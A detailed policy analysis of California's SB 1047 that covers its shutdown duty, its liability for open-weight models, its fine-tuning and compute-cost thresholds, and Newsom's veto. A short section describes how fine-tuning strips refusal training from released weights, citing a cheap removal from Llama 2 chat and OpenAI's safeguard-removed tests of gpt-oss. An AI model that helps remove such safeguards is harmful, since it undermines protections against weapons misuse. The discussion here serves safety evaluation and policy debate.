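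Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and OpenAI can still contest the allegations.

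Bonta is seeking an injunction against a developer without relying on any AI statute, after an incident far smaller than a critical harm. That weakens Ramaswamy's complaint that SB 1047's remedies were "extraordinary". The remedies he warned about include a court order to change how a company tests its models, and the state is seeking one under laws that no opponent of SB 1047 proposed to repeal.

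Companies that objected to SB 1047's vague terms now face the general laws, which are vaguer. The bill would have required a developer to write a protocol, follow it and take reasonable care, and it listed four factors for a court to weigh. Terms in the general laws such as "unfair" and "nuisance" give a company much less guidance.

But existing law has clear gaps. Part of the case rests on deception, and a developer that had promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue on that ground. Bonta also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Under SB 1047, if the models were covered ones, he could have demanded the company's unredacted protocol and audit report, and OpenAI would have had to report safety incidents without being asked. Some of the 80 episodes might not have qualified, since an incident had to demonstrably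 raise the risk of a critical harm.

Foreseeability, the central idea in the tool argument, may be the hardest problem. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and much of his evidence is what OpenAI knew about its models' abilities and its years of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. His case would have been weaker against a company that had tested and warned less. When liability depends on what a developer knew, careful developers are easier to sue than those that investigate risks less. SB 1047 would have reduced this disadvantage by requiring every covered developer to test its models and keep the results.

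## Objections about open-weight models and the shutdown duty

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor its use, repair its safeguards and shut it down. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't do any of this with copies that other people hold. SB 1047 required the same care from both kinds of company, and many opponents predicted that it would end large open-weight models.

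Their letters usually run several predictions together. In the letter that the House Science Committee Democrats posted, Lofgren gets through liability, kill switches and small companies' access to models in one paragraph. Li does much the same in her op-ed. Taken apart, the predictions are these:

- The shutdown duty would rule out open release, because nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded.
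- Developers would stop publishing weights for fear of liability when strangers misuse them.
- Startups, universities and safety researchers would lose the models they work with.

Researchers would lose access to models only if the shutdown duty or the fear of liability stopped companies from publishing them, so most of the argument is about those two possibilities.

### What a developer had to be able to switch off

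Y Combinator claimed that the kill switch and the testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development", as quoted in Wiener's July 1 reply. It is undisputed that a downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine and that its developer has no connection to it. A duty to shut down such copies would have banned open release, but a duty limited to the developer's own machines would not have affected it. The Legislature rewrote the wording twice that summer.

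| Text | What a "full shutdown" meant stopping |
|---|---|
| June 5 | The model, its copies and its derivatives, on machines in the custody, control or possession of the developer or a cluster operator |
| June 20, with the same gap still there on August 2 | "Any of" the following: the training of a covered model; a covered model; all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Final | "All of" the following: the training of a covered model; a covered model "controlled by a developer"; all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

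The bill's June 5 text made clear whose machines it meant, but its exception for some licenses was clumsy. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Assembly privacy committee tried to simplify the definition but created a new problem in doing so.

In the June 20 wording, the phrase "controlled by a developer" limits the derivatives but not the covered model. Ramaswamy, writing for a16z on August 2, concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not". This was ordinary legal reasoning, since courts often presume that legislators who put a limit in one clause and leave it out of the next did so on purpose.

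The other reading starts from the bill's definition of a derivative, which included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". Under that definition, a copy on a stranger's laptop is a derivative outside the developer's control, so the shutdown duty doesn't apply to it, and "a covered model" means only the copy the developer kept. This is the better reading, because the alternative would have required something impossible. It also matches the committee's explanation that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control". But weights are a computer file, and the developer's copy is no more the original than a downloaded one, so the bill should have spelled out the difference if it depended on it.

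Wiener told the two investment firms on July 1 that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. He also believed that no earlier version had required anything else. In his August 11 reply to Lofgren, he wrote that the bill "is clear" on the point and gave open-sourcing as his example. He was right about the intention and probably about the legal effect, but he was wrong to call the text clear, since the June 5 wording had been plainer than the wording he was defending.

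The August amendments settled this by adding the missing phrase to "a covered model". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, explains that developers have no shutdown duty for copies of released weights that other people use, because those copies are not under the developer's control. Calvin's list of the August changes omits this one, although it addressed one of the loudest complaints about the bill. Opponents who raised the problem in July or early August were partly right, because they had found a real drafting fault, but the bill that Newsom vetoed no longer had it.

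### Whether anyone could pull the plug

Li and Lofgren worried about both the developer of a model and the people who build on it. Li wrote that programmers would hesitate if they thought "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would want to rely on an AI system whose developer "could pull the plug at any time". NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, went further and claimed that nobody would develop open-source AI, because competitors could shut down their work.

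None of this could have happened to a downloaded copy. The committee's staff expected developers to put the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The only competitor with that power would have been the model's developer, and only over copies it still controlled.

Lofgren's description fits closed models, whose makers can already withdraw them. Thousands of businesses buy access on those terms, so her claim about entrepreneurs was false when she wrote it.

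The July text gave startups one new reason to worry, because it let the state ask a court to order a model's shutdown or deletion. Ramaswamy warned that businesses relying on the model might suddenly lose access. The law firm Orrick (2024) read this remedy as covering models and derivatives "controlled by developers". If that was right, customers of closed models would have borne the risk, while a startup running its own downloaded copy would have been safe from it, so the remedy gave startups a reason to prefer open models until August.

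The California Legislature's final text left a smaller gap. It required cloud companies to be able to shut down any resources that certain customers were using "to train or operate models under the customer's control". A customer running downloaded weights on a rented cluster could have been cut off, a case the committee overlooked when it reassured the open-source community. But the rule applied only to customers using enough computing to train a covered model, and a cloud company can already turn off any customer's machines.

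Ramaswamy also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which criminals can use as easily as the police. The comparison would be good if developers had to hide a switch in the weights, but the ability to stop jobs in one's own data center is much less dangerous, because an attacker who could abuse it would already have broken in. He added that every model would need a switch, since a developer can't know before training whether a model will be covered. But coverage depended on the amount of computing and its price at the start of training, and a company about to spend $100 million usually has an estimate of both.

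### Responsibility for copies that others hold

The final text settled the shutdown dispute but left developers partly responsible for released copies. The words "controlled by the developer" limit the duties on security, shutdown and incident reports, so a developer who published weights would not have had to shut down copies outside its control. Those words do not limit the duty to test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk, the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards for them, or the ban on releasing a model whose derivatives are too dangerous.

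Opponents were therefore right that developers would remain responsible for a model after releasing it, and Wiener's assurances about shutdown did not address this objection. At the June hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers "may be held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control". Lofgren thought the "natural response" would be for developers to stop releasing open models. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, made the same prediction in a message attached to the September *Open Letter*. He wrote that the open-source community relies on models trained by big organizations, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organizations to publish the weights.

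How much risk developers would have run depends on the version of the bill. Before June 20, a developer whose model had no exemption had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using it to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. For a published model, that came close to a duty to control what strangers did with it. The committee replaced this requirement with a more general duty to prevent critical harms by the model and its derivatives. It also dropped a requirement that developers try to trace a model's actions to "any user responsible", and asked only that the actions be traceable to the model.

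On August 8, after those changes, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face compared a general-purpose open model to a word processor, whose maker can't give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also warned that controlling users would damage their privacy. This warning would have been stronger in early June, when the bill would have required developers to identify users.

The word processor is a poor comparison because the bill covered only harms that a model materially enabled. A kidnapper without a word processor can write the note by hand, so the software doesn't "materially enable" the crime. The August amendments reinforced this limit by excluding harms that the developer hadn't caused or materially enabled by creating or releasing the model. Calvin gives the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one. If the bad actor could have made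 a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, Calvin says, the original developer isn't responsible. According to the unsigned summary, judges would probably ask whether the bad actor could have caused the harm anyway.

The developer who publishes the first open model at a new level of ability would therefore run the greatest legal risk. The next company to publish a similar model could argue that an attacker would otherwise have used the earlier one. This comparison resembles the marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to measure. The bill would also have put the greatest burden on the releases that opponents most wanted to protect, those that made new abilities available to everyone.

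None of these opponents gives evidence about how developers respond to liability, but their prediction is plausible. A company that sells access to a closed model earns money from each customer, which can offset the risk of a lawsuit. A company that gives its weights away earns much less from them directly, so even a modest risk might deter it from releasing them.

a16z also complained that SB 1047 "privileges" closed models, but Ramaswamy's main example is a weak one. The July bill provided for an advisory committee on open-source AI, and he feared that its guidelines could only add to developers' burdens. In the June 20 text, the committee's evaluation guidelines were for open models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms", so they would hardly have touched the dangerous ones. He was right that the committee offered open developers little, since the tax credits it might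 propose would need another law. The August amendments abolished the agency that was to appoint it. A stronger case for his complaint is that the same duty costs an open developer more, because a closed developer can correct a mistake after release.

### Who answers for a modified model

The fine-tuning rule decided when responsibility for a model passed from its original developer to someone who modified it. After the August amendments, responsibility shifted only if the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

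In this example, a developer publishes the weights of a covered model, and three firms adapt it to summarize hospital records. Computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. The table does not account for the apparent drafting error in the definition of derivatives.

| The firm spends | Operations used | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 4 × 10^23 | The original developer. The firm has no duties |
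| $12 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | The original developer, because the firm passed the cost threshold but not the compute threshold |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | The firm, which becomes the developer of a new covered model and needs its own protocol, tests and audits |

At $1 per 10^18 operations, the $10 million condition makes no difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost $30 million. It would matter once computing became cheaper. At 25 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a firm could pass the compute threshold for $7.5 million and still have no duties. The condition also protected small firms if the state agency lowered the compute threshold, which it could do starting in 2027, because the agency could not change the dollar figure.

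Ramaswamy wrongly wrote on August 2 that the law would apply to everyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way". The bill placed almost all the safety duties on developers, and someone who modified a model counted as one only if they passed the fine-tuning threshold. He was right that this threshold had no cost condition at the time, so cheaper computing would gradually have brought smaller firms under the law.

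Supporters simplified the rule too. In a reply to members of Congress on the SafeSecureAI site, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice wrote that responsibility passes to anyone who spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning. This leaves out the compute threshold. The original developer would still have had to answer for the version made by the firm that spent $12 million.

Calvin describes another August change that helped open models. A firm often can't know how much fine-tuning a downloaded model has already had, so the amendments clarified that only the firm's own work counts. If one firm fine-tuned a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and published the result, and a second firm added another 2 × 10^25, neither would become a developer. Calvin expected courts to stop people from deliberately dividing up the work.

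Each of these protections for people who modify a model left more responsibility with the company that trained it. The bill made developers answer for copies that others had fine-tuned with nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee's staff had written in June, "It is not clear that this is possible." They noted that, according to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of training, far below a third.

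### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The strongest objection that remained after August follows from those figures. Developers usually give a model further training to make it refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals out. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200.

SB 1047 counted "removing safeguards" as a "post-training modification" and required a developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests assessed the risks of such changes. A closed developer could point to its filters, monitoring and power to ban customers, but an open developer would have had to show that the model posed no unreasonable risk even after someone had removed its safeguards. If the model without safeguards could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, publishing the weights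 would probably have broken the law.

SB 1047 would have effectively banned the open release of sufficiently dangerous models, although it never mentions such a ban. Wiener's statement that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development" was therefore too strong.

Supporters could reply that a safety law is meant to do this, because nobody can recall published weights, as Bengio had pointed out. The committee's staff thought the bill would prohibit use "only in extreme cases" of unreasonable risk.

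Opponents objected to the bill's effect on open models for different reasons. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, told Newsom in the *Open Letter* to regulate uses and not to "make people scared to develop and release open source models". Jed White, who co-founded a startup called Andi, called open source "the path to safety", arguing that many people can find and fix problems in a model that anyone can inspect. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, written before the June 20 amendments, predicted more cautiously that the bill would ban no existing open model but would gradually phase out open release near the frontier.

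Lofgren concedes that the risks of publishing potentially dangerous models may justify the precaution, but writes that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Her evidence is the July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which she summarizes as advice to monitor open-weight models and not restrict them "at this time".

That is accurate but incomplete. The NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to respond, if necessary by restricting access to weights. It measured risk by what open weights add to the tools people already have.

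The NTIA advised against restricting open-weight models as a class. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a particular model, open or closed, if an unreasonable risk remained. A supporter could accept the NTIA's whole report and still want the bill, particularly since developers' tests would have supplied some of the evidence the agency lacked. An opponent could answer that the NTIA wanted federal officials to weigh that evidence. Under the bill, a company's lawyers would have weighed it first and might well have held back safe models along with dangerous ones.

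Which side is right probably depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model would substantially help someone kill thousands of people once its safeguards were removed, publishing it is hard to defend as reasonable care. The opponents' case is much stronger for models that only might be dangerous, because test results are uncertain and a company that gives its model away has little reason to fight over a borderline case. Neither side estimated how many models would fall into each group.

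OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, later showed that the kind of test the bill called for was possible. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested the larger one with its safeguards removed, fine-tuning it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the level that the company's own policy treats as high risk, though outsiders can dispute the method.

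### What startups and researchers stood to lose

Nobody disputes that many people depend on open models. Lofgren pointed out that small companies have access to advanced AI only because bigger ones publish it. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organizations, warned that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make startups rely more on proprietary systems. Cole Roberts, who runs the healthcare company Tulip Trials, wrote to Newsom that the company could not do its work without open-source AI.

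Academics made a similar case. Li said open development is "vital to academia" and asked how universities would train students without access to the right models. University of California academics who signed a collective statement also feared the bill would harm open-weight releases. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Newsom the bill would "kill" open-source model development, which he called "essential for AI research including work on AI safety".

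Gonzalez has a good point about safety research. Researchers studying how a model reaches its answers need to examine the numbers inside it as it works, and a company that sells access over the internet normally shows them only the text the model produces. They also need weights to study how easily people can remove safeguards. A law that cut off the supply of open weights could slow the research that would make the law's own tests more reliable.

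But under the bill, researchers and students could have kept using the models they had in 2024 and any future models of the same size. Wiener noted in July that no publicly released model had reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Meta published its largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, later that month, and it was below the threshold too. The bill could have denied researchers and students only open models that were more expensive than any that existed and that their developers judged too risky to publish.

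That could still be a serious loss, because some dangers may appear only in the most capable models. The final text barred making a risky model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", and it exempted "reasonable evaluation", so a developer could have shared such a model privately, and a university team could probably have tested it under contract. But the company would have chosen the team, and a well-known laboratory would have been more likely to get access than a graduate student with an unusual idea or a critic the company disliked.

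In return, the bill offered academics CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. It would have addressed Li's complaint that universities have far less computing power than large companies, and Lofgren supported it. The August amendments moved it toward the University of California. Even if the Legislature had paid for it, computing time is only a partial substitute for a finished model that cost $100 million to train.

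### Open releases since the veto

Open-weight models have flourished since September 2024, though mostly outside the United States. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and other Chinese companies followed with large open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

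These releases happened without SB 1047 in force, so they neither refute the opponents' predictions about the law nor vindicate the veto. Perhaps the bill would have stopped some of them, but nobody knows which. It probably would not have stopped R1, since DeepSeek reported training costs far below $100 million.

Meta's case shows the risk of reading too much into the record. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. If SB 1047 had been in force, opponents would surely have blamed it for his caution.

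The AI Alliance predicted that startups would have to rely on proprietary systems under SB 1047. That prediction now looks too pessimistic about access, because even if every American developer had stopped publishing open-weight models, startups could have downloaded Chinese ones. An opponent might reply that depending on Chinese models would be little better.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not test these objections either. A company can publish weights under it without facing the two provisions that opponents of SB 1047 feared most, the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

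## Objections to the compute and cost thresholds

The shutdown duty, the audits and the ban on releasing a dangerous model applied only to covered models, so a developer whose models stayed under the bill's thresholds could ignore them. Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, while Chilson and his co-signers complained in June that a company could train the same model a little later than its rival and face no rules. The eight groups that wrote to Newsom in August said that nobody could work out what a training run cost. Newsom objected that size and cost were the wrong things to measure.

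These views are hard to reconcile. If nobody can calculate the cost of a training run, Ramaswamy can't know that startups will exceed $100 million. And if cheaper computing takes companies out of the bill's scope, as Chilson argued, it can't also bring them into it.

### Why the bill had two conditions

The version that the Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that would perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test allowed for progress in methods, since researchers keep getting more ability out of each operation and a smaller run in 2027 might match a 10^26 run from 2024.

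According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics expected many models to pass 10^26 operations in the near future and feared that the performance test would cover small models with only roughly comparable performance. Wiener responded at a town hall by announcing that a model would also have to cost at least $100 million to train to be covered, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, said the aim was to reach "an extraordinarily small number of companies".

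The June 5 amendment made this change and deleted the performance test. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, has the final wording. To calculate the training cost, the developer multiplies the computing it used by "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as it "reasonably" assesses them. Salaries, data and negotiated discounts don't count. If the state agency had not set a new compute figure by 2027, 10^26 would have stayed in force.

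The amendment dismayed some supporters. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi called it "The Big Flip" because the law would now loosen as computing got cheaper, instead of tightening as methods improved.

### What cheaper computing does

If 10^18 operations cost p dollars at market price, a run of 10^26 operations costs p × $100 million. When p is 1 or more, the compute condition determines which models the bill covers. When p is below 1, the cost condition does, and a run must exceed 10^26 ÷ p operations to be covered.

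| Price of 10^18 operations | Cost of a 10^26 run | A run must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $110 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| $0.70 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| $0.25 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |

Foley & Lardner treated the two conditions as roughly equivalent in July 2024, but they may already have stopped being so. thezvi cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had estimated a few months earlier that a 10^26 run would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower figure, any run expensive enough to meet the cost condition would also have met the compute condition, so the compute condition had no effect.

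In the June letter that R Street Institute posted, Chilson and his co-signers called it "nonsensical" that the bill would regulate a company "in perpetuity" for training a model above the threshold, while a competitor could train one six months later and face "no regulation at all".

The objection holds for models near the $100 million threshold. If compute prices halve every two years, a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations that costs $110 million at market prices would cost about $93 million six months later. Two companies could train identical models six months apart, and only the first would need a protocol and an auditor. "In perpetuity" is a slight overstatement, since the annual compliance statement was due only while the model remained in use or available. But the bill fixed a model's cost at the start of training, so falling prices would not have released the first company from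 these requirements.

The problem is smaller for larger runs. A rival copying a model of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have had to wait about 14 months for its cost to fall below $100 million. Ramaswamy wrote that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. Even with prices halving every two years, that growth would nearly triple the cost of the biggest runs annually, so frontier developers would have stayed well above the bill's cost threshold. thezvi took some comfort from this, because anyone training on whatever $100 million would buy in 2026 would be following someone who had already trained a bigger model.

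The cost threshold is adequate only if danger is confined to frontier models. If a model built in 2025 could help a novice make a pathogen, an equally capable model would still be dangerous in 2028, when a company could train it for much less. The first developer's published protocol might help others prepare, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to test the cheaper model. Staff at the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that if 10^26 models became both cheap and dangerous, the Legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

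The state agency could not have extended the bill to models costing less than $100 million by lowering the compute figure. Suppose that in 2027 it had cut the figure to 5 × 10^25 operations while compute cost $1 per 10^18 operations. A run of that size would have cost $50 million, so the bill still would not have covered it. At any price of a dollar or less, lowering the figure would have changed nothing, while raising it could have removed models from the bill's coverage. Nobody in the debate seems to have pointed this out, though it answers much of Ramaswamy's complaint about the "unchecked discretion" of the Frontier Model Division, which held the power to change the figure in the July text. He also wrote that the bill put no guardrails on that power, but the committee's June amendments had required the Division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target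 the models that posed the greatest risk.

Ramaswamy's worry about discretion made more sense for the fine-tuning threshold, which had no cost condition until the August amendments.

### Andreessen Horowitz's forecast

Ramaswamy wrote on August 2 that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year", and called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups.

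Ramaswamy's letter for Andreessen Horowitz first argued that even early-stage startups already "have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold". Its evidence was that several of the firm's own investments had raised well over $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it on a single training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Anthropic, already one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, had released that model six weeks before Ramaswamy wrote the letter.

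The forecast is based on a misreading of the fine-tuning threshold, which applied only to models made "by fine-tuning a covered model". Ramaswamy quoted this clause, then counted at least three existing models above the threshold's figure: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. None of them was made by fine-tuning a covered model. No known model had passed the 10^26 threshold for covered models, so there were none to fine-tune. He had applied a test for modifying a very large model to the whole training of smaller ones. Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, is below even the figure he used.

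Supporters exaggerated in the other direction. The committee's staff wrote in June that a covered model would need roughly ten times the computing of any model then in existence. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had already been released, took 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold.

Ramaswamy called the outcome nearly certain mainly because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. By making computing cheaper, Moore's law would help a startup afford 10^26 operations, but it would also lower the market cost of those operations, and the bill would not apply once that cost fell below $100 million. A company could meet the cost condition only by spending more.

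His analogy has the same flaw. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" by counting their operations per second, and a modern phone would exceed those limits. Those limits had no price condition, which is the feature the Legislature had added to SB 1047 two months before he wrote. Against the May text, his argument would have been a good one. (At the speed he gives for an iPhone 14, 15.8 trillion operations per second, one phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.)

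Readers can check the forecast against Epoch AI's table of large models, which runs to mid-2025. The August 2024 column uses the same estimates for models released by the date of Ramaswamy's letter.

| What is counted | August 2, 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an estimated 3 × 10^25 operations or more, Ramaswamy's measure | 4 | 12 |
| Models above 10^26 operations | 0 | 1, or 2 with Claude Opus 4 |
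| Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | 0 | 1, possibly 2 |

The number he was counting did triple within a year, and perhaps more than tripled, since the table lists several other models without a figure. But the bill did not regulate that number. The first model known to have passed 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would cost over $100 million at any price above 22 cents per 10^18 operations. The figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is a guess within a range that starts at half the threshold. Even if it is right, the bill would have covered the model only at a price above 67 cents.

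In one sense, a startup was the first to cross the threshold, because xAI was less than two years old. But xAI could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, so it was very different from the small companies that opponents described.

The longer-range forecasts seem to support Ramaswamy more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different method, dividing an estimate of the world's total stock of AI computing among models of different sizes, and forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Both found that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows at an increasing rate.

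But they left out the cost condition. If the price fell to 25 cents, the bill would cover only runs above 4 × 10^26. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest training run it knew of. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies increasingly withhold such information about their most capable systems, so an outsider can't say how many models would now meet both conditions. It also finds that a small number of organizations increasingly dominate the frontier, contrary to what Ramaswamy expected.

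### Pricing a training run

In an August letter that R Street Institute posted, the eight groups argued that the term "average market price" reflects a misunderstanding of how companies buy cloud computing. They pointed to custom prices, incentives and discounts for long contracts, and concluded that finding an average would be "difficult to impossible".

Clark's two estimates illustrate the objection. He put the same 10^26 run at $70 million or $110 million depending on the chip, so a careful developer could have landed on either side of the $100 million threshold. But the uncertainty matters only for runs between 1 × 10^26 and about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Above that, both estimates exceed $100 million, and Grok-3 would have cost $322 million at the lower estimate's rate.

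In cases of doubt, the wording favored the developer, who made the assessment and only had to make it reasonably. The groups said developers would be "subject to regulatory whim" and linked this to the Government Operations Agency's power to revise definitions, but the agency had no power over the dollar figure, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech explained. The fine-tuning clause was a better example of confusing drafting. The same blog described fine-tuned derivatives as copies that had received at least 3 × 10^25 operations, when the bill's wording was "not exceeding" that amount.

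Chilson and his co-signers had also worried that the Frontier Model Division would have an incentive to search through companies' finances. Using market prices made such searches less useful, because a regulator who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could calculate the cost without seeing its accounts. thezvi welcomed the use of market prices in the penalty clause as a defense against "Hollywood Accounting", in which companies invent convenient costs on paper.

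The more serious difficulty is deciding which operations to count. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, and they train small models to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. If a company uses 10^26 operations to train a large model and then distills it into a small one, it is unclear whether those operations count toward the small model's total. Bommasani and colleagues list this among the problems with compute thresholds, but neither letter raised it.

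Some critics also warn against letting companies decide whether a law applies to them. After New York adopted a rule on AI, many companies concluded that it did not apply to them. SB 1047 gave developers some of the same latitude in assessing cost, though a company that had used several times 10^26 operations would have struggled to claim that its model fell below the cost threshold.

### Newsom's reasons

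Newsom (2024) based his veto almost entirely on objections to what the bill measured. He did not dispute the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. His message does not mention shutdown, open-weight models or perjury, and on penalties he wrote only that bad actors should face severe ones.

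Newsom mainly argued that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so a law about large models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

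The claim that small models could be dangerous was reasonable. The committee's staff had written that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a critical harm. When Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 operations in 2025, it found none. A model designed to work with viruses would therefore have fallen far below the bill's threshold, however dangerous it was. DeepSeek's R1, released four months after the veto, was related evidence that a capable model could be trained cheaply.

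But a law that misses some dangerous models is still better than no law, unless it does damage itself. Newsom named two kinds of damage, harm to innovation and false reassurance. He offered no evidence for the second, and it isn't obvious that Californians would have worried less about small models because the state was auditing large ones. He could have asked for a wider bill, but that would have increased the harm to innovation and alarmed the startups whose complaints had led Wiener to narrow it.

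The point about deployment suits some harms much better than others. A model can discriminate when it screens job applicants but not when it writes birthday poems, so it makes sense to regulate the use. SB 1047 targeted weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where the person who causes the harm chooses the use without asking permission. Responding to the veto, thezvi argued that restrictions on use can't be enforced against users, let alone against the systems. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before it is deployed. The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 happened during an evaluation, so a rule covering only deployed systems would not have applied to it.

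Newsom had a stronger case when he called adaptability "critical". The bill could adapt only through the agency's compute figure, and at prices of a dollar or less, changing that figure could only shrink the law's reach. This supports his point, though he did not make the argument himself.

### Compute as a first filter

In their 2025 report for Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues compare four things a law might measure: the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's test results, and its effects, such as the number of users.

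A company can estimate a training run's compute while budgeting for it, before there is a model to test or any users to count. SB 1047 needed a trigger that developers could check that early because it required protections against theft before training began. Newsom wanted to consider how a system is deployed, but the developer may not know that until the end of development. Compute is also relatively easy to measure, and a cloud company can sometimes confirm the figure.

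A compute threshold has clear weaknesses. Models that produce video or work with proteins use very different amounts of computing from language models. Methods improve quickly, so the threshold needs frequent updating. Compute is also a poor measure of risk that depends on how widely people use a model.

The shift toward computing at the time of use has made the problem worse, because newer models can use a great deal of compute on each question and none of it counts as training. Very large training runs have also been slow to arrive for practical reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI would have had to tie up around half of its chips for three months. It needed them to run experiments and answer customers, and the researcher thought such a run would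 be "pretty irresponsible". If companies improve their models mostly by other means, a threshold on training compute will become less useful for identifying the dangerous ones.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. They like the idea of basing thresholds on tests for dangerous abilities, but note that experts must first agree on which tests to trust.

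SB 1047 was closer to this design while it still had the limited duty exemption, which spared developers most of the duties if their models were not hazardous. After the exemption was removed, developers had to complete the full set of paperwork and audits for every model over the threshold, although the ban on release still depended on the model's risk.

The report's description of SB 1047 is incomplete because it mentions the $100 million condition but omits the 10^26-operation condition. It is still a roughly accurate summary of how the bill would have worked once computing got cheaper.

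### The thresholds that became law

The bill took its compute figure from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report models above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump has since rescinded the order. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, which 33 publicly known models had reached by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. The Act also lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a panel of scientists can raise an alert about a model below the threshold. These provisions fairly directly address Newsom's worry about small models.

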